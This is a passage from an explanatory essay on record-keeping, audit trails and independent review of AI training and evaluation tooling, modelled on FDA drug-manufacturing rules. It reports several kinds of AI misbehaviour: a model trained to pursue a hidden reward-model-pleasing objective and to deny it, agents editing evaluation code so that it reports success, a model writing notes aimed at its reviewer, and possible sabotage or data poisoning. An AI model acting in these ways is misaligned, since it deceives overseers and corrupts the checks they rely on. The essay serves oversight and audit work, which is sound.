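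To test how much a company could gain this way, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so a company could gain four places by submitting the same model twice and withdrawing the lower score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, but the experiment doesn't depend on their opinions. The researchers recommend that the site permanently publish the result of every model submitted, including private ones.

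An AI lab still needs trial runs, because evaluation software often fails at first. It can follow the FDA's rule for checking instruments by testing the software with an older model whose score it already knows, or by running the new model on practice questions. Any run of the new model on the real questions then counts. The lab should exclude a run only for a reason that would also apply to a passing run, such as a lost connection. The FDA requires a documented scientific justification for excluding a drug test result, and the excluded result stays in the record with the investigation.

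This rule would be excessive for ordinary research, in which someone may run an evaluation 50 times a day to see how a model is developing. The lab needs it for evaluations it uses to decide whether to release a model and for those whose scores it publishes. The lab should still record development runs automatically, because a manager may later want to cite one.

### What to record

No agreed standard exists for such records. The US standards agency NIST wrote in 2026, when it asked for comments on draft advice about automated benchmarks, that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that includes a log of the evaluation as it was actually run, differences between runs, version history, and how others can get the data. A lab could combine such proposals with the lessons of the warning letters:

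| Item | For a training run | For an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number assigned at launch, who launched the run, and its purpose | The same, plus the exact version of the model |
| Code | Versions of the training code and every library | Versions of the harness, the model's tools and the test environment |
| Data | Each dataset's fingerprint and number of examples, and the filters applied | The questions and stored answers, with their version |
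| Graders | Version, instructions and weight of every reward | Version and instructions of every grader |
| Grader inputs | The exact text each grader received and the score it returned | The same |
| Settings | Data mixture, learning rate, penalties and random seeds | System prompt, time and token limits, sampling settings and number of attempts |
| Outcome | Saved versions, measurements and the reason the run ended | Every transcript and score, including crashes and refusals |
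| Changes | Old value, new value, time, person and reason | The same, plus every excluded result and the reason |
| Approvals | Who allowed the run and who accepted the model | Who set the pass limit, when, and who accepted the result |

The lab should save each grader's input as the grader receives it. If the lab saves only what the environment sent, its records won't show a fault that occurs in between. For example, stored episodes would not have revealed that the reasoning was being graded by accident, because episodes are supposed to contain the reasoning.

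When a grader is another company's model, that company may change the model without renaming it, so the lab should record the most specific version available and the date. The lab should also regularly rescore a fixed set of answers to detect changes.

Software should assign the run number before any result exists and write it to storage that the researcher can't edit, so that a deleted run leaves a gap in the numbers. Drug companies have long done the same on paper. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages because a missing page is easy to notice, and suggests that companies issue numbered forms and account for every one. A lab can also compare its list of runs with its processor records. If the processors spent six hours serving the new model to the evaluation harness and the list shows only one two-hour run, someone should find out what happened in the other four hours.

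Labs should keep records of abandoned training runs because they may contain the best evidence of a fault. When a model starts behaving oddly, engineers often go back to an earlier version and change something. If they delete the records of the training they discarded, nobody can later find out which episodes caused the odd behaviour or check whether the same environment affected another model.

### What an evaluation's log can reveal

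A score alone can't show why a model passed or failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a full log into three parts: everything the agent received, including its instructions and tools; each step it took, including error messages; and its final answer, together with the grader's input, rubric and decision. They include the grading because a brittle or inconsistent grader can misjudge even clear work.

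The researchers tried this on the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse than the less capable ones. Judge models then read the complete logs, and people checked the results. The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

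The benchmark's usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent would complete correctly five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average for 13 agents from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. That is 10.4 of 50 tasks before and 10 of 25 after, so the faulty tasks had contributed almost no successes. The faults weren't visible in the old scores because an impossible task looks the same as a very hard one.

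Some agents have also edited evaluation code to make it report success, according to examples that Kirgis and colleagues collected. A program outside the agent's environment should therefore write the log, and the agent should not have permission to change it. The FDA wants the same separation between people who run tests and people who can alter the results.

### Finding a hidden objective in the training data

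Keeping training data takes more effort than keeping evaluation logs, but a 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests it can be worthwhile. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an undesirable objective and asked four teams to find it.

The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on artificial articles, memos and other documents that described these errors as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also began to exploit the other five. It would even exploit a new error that it had only just read about. This showed that the model had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models liked, rather than just 47 learned habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit this tendency.

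Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

| Team | Access | Time until it found the key documents | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 | Weights and data, but not allowed one tool for studying the model's internals | 6 hours | 10 hours |
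| 4 | Questions and answers only | Never, after more than 14 hours | More than 70 hours |

The artificial documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences in one dataset, or 0.01 percent. Teams 1 and 2 found them with a tool that identifies patterns in the model's internal activity and shows which training texts activate each pattern. Team 3 tricked the model into mentioning reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team good search terms. The team first found the documents by searching for an invented person's name it had noticed in another dataset.

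The researchers had meant to remove certain private notes from the fine-tuning data, but a filtering error left tags from these notes in 44 of about 70,000 examples. Team 2 also noticed these tags and used them to make the model reveal more. An archive copy cleaned up later would not have contained the tags, so a lab should keep the data exactly as the model received them.

The data also let teams rule out explanations. Team 4, which didn't have the data, noticed several odd behaviours but couldn't tell whether someone had trained the model directly to produce each one. Anyone with the data could see that the training examples did not demonstrate all of them, so at least some had another cause. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviours.

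The experiment can't show exactly how much the data helped. There were only four teams, which differed in size and experience, and team 4 lacked the model's weights as well as its data. Team 3 is the most useful comparison because in practice it used only questions, answers and searches of the data. The task was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, since the documents stated the key facts in plain English. A real objective might come from millions of slightly wrong scores, with no document that describes it. In that case, the record of what each grader received and returned would probably be more useful than the training documents.

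A lab that can't keep everything should keep all of its small datasets and sample only the huge ones, because random samples often miss rare causes. In this experiment, a random sample of 1 percent of the 4.5 million sequences would probably have been enough, since it would contain four or five of the artificial documents on average. A sample of 0.1 percent would have a 64 percent chance of containing none. The lab should also keep a list of where every document came from, so that it can collect some of the documents it didn't save again.

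### Who reviews the records, and how long to keep them

Ava had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails. The FDA expects people who review a record to review its change history at the same time, before they release a batch. A reviewer who sees only the final result can't tell whether there were earlier ones.

For most runs at an AI lab, a program can do the first review by checking that no field is empty, the fingerprints match, and no run numbers are missing. For an evaluation that decides a release, someone outside the team that built the model should read the full list of runs, exclusions and changes before managers see the score. The reviewer should begin with changes made after a result appeared, since these are the most likely to have been made because of that result.

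The right to delete or alter records should belong to someone whose work isn't evaluated using those records. The FDA recommends that drug companies choose system administrators this way, and it accepts shared accounts only for viewing data. AI agents that launch runs or edit code also need their own accounts, or nobody will be able to tell an agent's change from a researcher's.

Part 11 requires audit trails to be kept at least as long as the records they cover, but it doesn't specify how long an AI lab should keep those records. A sensible minimum is as long as anyone uses the model or a later model trained on its outputs, because faults can pass from one to the other, as OpenAI's goblins did. The lab could then keep the smaller records, such as settings, changes, approvals and scores, for another five years, the period the FDA asked Ava to review, and delete the bulky ones sooner.

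### The limits that cost, privacy and chance impose

Text is cheap to store. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes at about four bytes per token and fits on an ordinary laptop. If a large reinforcement learning run involves ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guessed for OpenAI, the text takes up about 40 terabytes, or perhaps twice that with the graders' inputs. Storing it costs a trivial amount compared with the training.

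Saved versions of the model take far more space. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes, so saving it every hour for 60 days would take nearly 2,900 terabytes. Screenshots and copies of whole test environments are also large. A lab can save the weights once a day and permanently keep only a few versions, from just before and after any important change.

Staff time may be the greater burden. The FDA's guidance on the scope of Part 11 describes concerns that some interpretations of the rule would significantly raise costs and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. Audit trails and record storage were among the main complaints. AI labs can avoid much of this work if their software fills in the record automatically. Staff then have to write only what the software can't record, such as why they stopped a run.

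Privacy sets a firmer limit on what a lab can keep, because training data and transcripts may include conversations that the company has promised users it will delete. The lab can keep such text apart from other records, restrict who can read it, and delete it on time. The audit trail should still show what kind of data the lab deleted, how much, when and why, so that a later investigator can tell a planned deletion from a missing file. But the investigator won't be able to read the deleted text, and so may never find a fault that depended on it.

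Companies may also refuse to show logs to outsiders because the logs contain trade secrets, or because published test questions can end up in training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Removing details can hide evidence, so the lab should keep the complete logs and edit only a copy.

Even a perfect record of code, data and settings doesn't let a lab repeat a run exactly. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model's score ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent over ten runs even at temperature zero, which should in theory give the same output every time. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the software groups requests, can change one token, and that may change every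 later step. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

A lab therefore needs to save the outputs as well as the settings, because it can't count on recreating them when a question comes up. If a model did something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, the transcript of that run may be the only evidence that it happened.

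## Who should check the tools, and what do current rules require?

A lab's records help only if the person reading them can recognise a fault and has the authority to stop the work. US drug makers must give that job to their quality unit. No law assigns anyone that job for the tools that train and evaluate AI models, so each lab decides who checks them.

### The power to reject

Section 211.22 of the US drug manufacturing rules gives the quality unit the authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished drug. The unit must also approve or reject any procedure or specification that could affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It can read the production records to check that someone has fully investigated each error. The production manager can't ship a rejected batch just because a customer is waiting.

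The quality unit's independence matters because the people who make a product usually have a deadline. The FDA's 2006 guidance on quality systems says the unit should remain independent of the manufacturing and development units. It allows one person to do both production and quality work in very limited circumstances, but then recommends that another qualified person who takes no part in production periodically review the quality work.

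At an AI lab, the same power would let someone outside the training team keep a faulty RL environment out of a run or reject an evaluation result. Someone who can only give advice has much less power. Some of the expert testers who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

### Three groups of possible reviewers

A lab can have its tools checked by the team that builds them, by a separate group inside the company, or by outsiders.

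| Reviewers | What they can see | Pressures on them | Faults they are well placed to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own team | All the code and data, and the reasons for past decisions | Its own deadline, and attachment to its own work | Coding errors |
| A separate internal group | Nearly everything, including trade secrets | The same employer, share price and release date | Wrong or missing requirements |
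| Outside reviewers | Whatever the lab agrees to show them | The need to keep their access, and sometimes fees or friendships | Conclusions that the evidence does not support |

The tool's own team should run most of the tests because it can run them every time the code changes. But if the team has misunderstood what the tool is for, its tests will probably have the same mistake. A separate group can compare the tool with what the lab needs. This group should have the power to reject the tools at the top of the lab's ranking, and its manager should not be responsible for meeting the release date. A lab too small for such a group could copy the FDA's arrangement for small companies and have an engineer from another team review the checks every few months.

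Anthropic had both employees and an outside group review its report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two other employees who wrote an internal review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote the outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR received redacted and unredacted versions of the draft, so it could judge whether the missing passages changed the argument.

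Outside reviewers also find mistakes that insiders miss. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence that Anthropic's models could not automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". An evaluation harness that treats an empty reply as a refusal makes the same kind of error.

Preparing for a review can also reveal faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

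But these were mostly reviews of written arguments and transcripts. A reviewer can read a careful report on a model's behaviour without testing the harness that produced its figures. To check the tools, someone has to run them on cases with known answers or read what the graders received.

### The company whose AI never mentioned validation

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators visited in October 2025 and found insects, filth and leaves in several parts of the building. The FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated April 2, adds that the company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes.

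Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its drug specifications, procedures and master production records (the instructions for making each product). The company had not reviewed these documents adequately, which the FDA cited as a violation of the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

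The investigators also found that Purolea had shipped drugs without process validation, meaning evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. Purolea replied that it had not known the law required validation, because the AI agent had never told it.

A reviewer who read the agents' documents carefully might have caught wrong statements, but could much more easily have missed a requirement the agents had left out. To find an omission, the reviewer needs a list of requirements from another source, in this case the regulations. The same applies at an AI lab. Suppose a model writes the specification for a grader and omits the requirement that the grader never receive the reasoning of the model it scores. If the model then writes code and tests that match the specification, every test passes, and a person who compares the code with the specification finds nothing wrong.

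The letter is weak evidence that AI caused Purolea's problems. Purolea's quality unit also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before drugs were released, so the company might have skipped process validation even without AI. The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself. Purolea has stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the AI's output.

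### When does an AI reviewer count as a second check?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so nobody there can read all of it closely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to write software and generate training data. If one model writes a data filter, tests it and then reviews it, a single misunderstanding can go unnoticed through all three steps.

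Anthropic uses AI to review pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview lists these reviews among the measures that can block a harmful action, along with sandboxes (closed test environments) and security for the model's weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists the reviews among such measures, and it includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

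When Anthropic launched a code review product in March 2026, it published results from its own use. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. The tool found issues in 84 percent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues each. Engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of its findings as wrong. The tool does not approve changes; Anthropic leaves that decision to a person.

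These figures are good evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but they don't measure how many bugs it misses. A reviewer that found only one bug in ten could also have an error rate below 1 percent. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (2025) comes closer to measuring missed bugs, because it tests AI reviewers on 1,000 real pull requests with known problems. Combining several reviews of the same change raised the F1 score by up to 44 percent. The scores are out of date because newer models program much better, but the gain from combining reviews suggests that a lab should not rely on a single review.

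A lab can measure its own reviewers by planting silent bugs in copies of real changes. Suppose it plants 100. An AI reviewer finds 80, a human engineer finds 60, and 55 of these are the same bugs. Together they find

80 + 60 − 55 = 85 bugs.

If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would be expected to miss 20 percent of 40 percent of the bugs, which is 8, and together they would find the other 92. In this example they miss 15, so the second reviewer adds less than its own score suggests. The lab should plant the kinds of bug that matter most for its tools, such as a reversed sign or a missing field, because a reviewer good at finding crashes may be poor at finding wrong rewards.

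An AI reviewer is most useful when it is independent of the model that wrote the code. It should come from a different model family if possible, since leading models tend to make similar mistakes. It should start from the written requirement, not from the author model's explanation or tests. The author model should not be able to influence the reviewer through comments in the code. This is a realistic worry because Mythos Preview once began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its work. The lab should avoid training the author model on the reviewer's verdicts, or it may learn to write code that the reviewer accepts whether or not the code is correct.

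Deliberate sabotage is another reason to separate a tool's author from its reviewer. If both are copies of one model with a bad goal, the reviewer may let the sabotage through. Anthropic's April assessment covers the risk that a model might hide weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models. It excludes "honest mistakes", such as a silent bug that a model writes by accident, even though the bug could do just as much damage to a training run.

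Redwood Research expects accidental faults to become more common as labs hand more of the work to AI. It thinks current models mainly try to do well in ways that training might check, so they seem likely to miss problems such as graders seeing a model's reasoning.

A person still has to approve the decisions that determine what the reviewer checks:

- the intended use of each important tool and the requirements it has to meet
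- the limits that count as a pass, before anyone sees the result
- changes to the code that assembles graders' inputs, to production rewards and to evaluations that decide a release
- changes to the AI reviewer's own instructions and permissions
- any decision to exclude a result or ignore a warning

For most other changes, an AI review and automatic tests may be enough if a person also reads a random sample. Requiring a person to approve every change would add little if they had only half a minute for each. Approval is useful only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reject a bad change, which the lab can test by planting faults and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

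### What two outside reviewers could and could not conclude

Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning shows how much an outsider can achieve by asking questions. Redwood struggled to assess some important claims because OpenAI's draft lacked crucial information. OpenAI's staff then added answers to all of Redwood's most important questions.

OpenAI did not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done, because the figure is commercially sensitive. Without that figure, Redwood could not publicly show that the pressure on the models' reasoning was too weak to matter.

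Redwood's verdict depended on how much it trusted OpenAI. If it assumed that the missing information supported OpenAI, the analysis looked very reasonable. If it ignored every unsupported claim, the analysis looked somewhat worse. If it assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to persuade readers, the analysis was "absolutely not convincing". An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could have compared the secret number with the published experiments and reported only whether the accident was larger or smaller. Readers would have to trust the auditor's comparison, but they would rely less on OpenAI's word.

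METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because it could read the internal version. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, October 2026). It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

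They agreed that risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement is therefore not an endorsement of the tools behind the report. As models become more capable, it becomes harder to argue that risk is low because their capabilities are limited, and the case for low risk depends more on whether the training and monitoring software works.

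The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

METR had reached a similar conclusion in May about Anthropic's argument on automated research, including the staff survey. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released the model. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

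Anthropic has since given outside evaluators better terms. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

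The first results show that reviewers can learn more without the public learning much more. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that these redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

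Whether METR is independent enough is disputed. One of Anthropic's criteria is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

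The last point seems the most serious. The law allows FDA investigators to enter drug factories, whereas METR's team can enter Anthropic's offices at the company's invitation. But that invitation covers how models are trained, which most outside evaluations do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, and he committed Anthropic to this.

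### What the law requires and what labs have only promised

The rules that apply to AI labs mostly cover a model's risks and mention only in passing the tools used to train and evaluate it.

| Rule | Status | What it requires that concerns tooling | What it leaves to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Documents on training, data filtering and evaluation methods | How to show that filters, graders and harnesses work |
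| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the Act | Rigorous evaluations, sample outputs and, usually, outside evaluators | How to test the rewards and filters used in training |
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The methods, and whether to hire an auditor |
| White House accord | Promise | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not yet clear, because the standards are unfinished |

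The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring information about these tools. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents on how they trained and tested each model, and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The documents must cover what the model is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from, and how the company cleaned and filtered the data. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the documents must also describe the evaluation criteria, the metrics, and how the company identifies the evaluations' limitations.

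A company could meet these duties by accurately describing a tool's design, even if the tool contains a bug. In OpenAI's sign-flip incident, for example, the company could have truthfully documented that the model was designed to write cheerful text. The Act does not require evidence that the reward code implemented the design.

Makers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. In principle, this requires a good harness, but the Act does not specify how to prove that one is good. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to fine companies that break these rules.

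**The EU's code of practice** for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluations that others could reproduce and that have internal validity, meaning that the results are not a product of flaws in the method. Signatories also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would expose a harness that returned an empty reply to every question, but they would have only a 34 percent chance of revealing a fault that affected 8 percent of replies.

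The code also asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators. Signatories may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. These provisions apply to evaluations of systemic risk, so a lab could follow them all and still have no evidence about a grader it used heavily in training.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from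 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report certain dangers. A lab that knew its safety harness was broken and published the score anyway could be breaking the law. A lab that had never checked the harness would be in a stronger legal position, because the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law might still change, as OpenAI suggested amendments to strengthen it in October 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The cyberpocalypse is here*).

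**The White House accord** of September 29, 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, one of which Anthropic describes as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

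The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. They could start by listing the tools and reading samples of what the graders receive, but they won't yet have an agreed standard to audit against. The standards could become the first American rules to call for evidence about graders, harnesses and data pipelines, if their drafters count such software as "internal controls". In banking and accounting, the term normally covers the systems that produce a company's figures. Even if the standards do cover this software, a company that broke the accord would not be breaking a law, because the accord is only a promise.

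### The case against formal inspection

Labs can reasonably keep some details of their tools secret. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Describing a reward model's weaknesses in detail might also teach users how to exploit them.

The FDA's letters suggest that inspectors can publish useful findings without revealing such secrets. The Purolea letter has many gaps marked "(b)(4)", the legal exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. These gaps hide which AI agent the company used and the names of several ingredients, but readers can still see which tests the company failed to do. An inspector could similarly report that a lab read 3,000 grader inputs and found two faults, without describing the tasks. But some conclusions depend on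 the secret itself, as Redwood's did.

Delay is a bigger problem for labs than for drug makers. The FDA's letter to Purolea came five months after the inspection, and a lab may release several models in that time. METR's review of models that Anthropic had in mid-July appeared in November, almost four months later. If an inspector had to approve every tool before use, labs would stop improving their tools or stop telling the inspector about changes. An inspector could avoid this by checking how the lab tests its tools and taking samples from current runs, much as the FDA inspects a factory without approving each batch. Evaluators who already work inside the lab can also start checking before a run has finished.

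Inspection can also turn into box-ticking, as drug companies' software validation did. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control and companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. She would prefer outside investigators to work like scientists, testing ideas about what might be wrong and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Others could then judge the investigators too, and a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

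Her argument is convincing about whether a model has dangerous goals, but much less so about the software around it. An inspector can check today whether a grader received the reasoning, whether a test machine could reach the internet, and whether the number of documents adds up, because these questions have definite answers. The inspector can also make box-ticking harder by choosing the samples and planting the test bugs instead of accepting the lab's own examples.

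Few people are qualified to check these tools. METR's team at Anthropic has six members, and Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The EU code makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

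The shortage of specialists is worst for judgements about a model's intentions. Many software testers could learn to check a harness with known cases or trace a canary string through a data pipeline, so a lab could save its specialists for the questions that need them. A general auditor might still miss a fault that an expert would recognise, such as a reward that looks sensible but encourages flattery. Generalists would therefore be better at confirming that a lab's tools do what the lab intended than at judging whether the lab intended the right thing.
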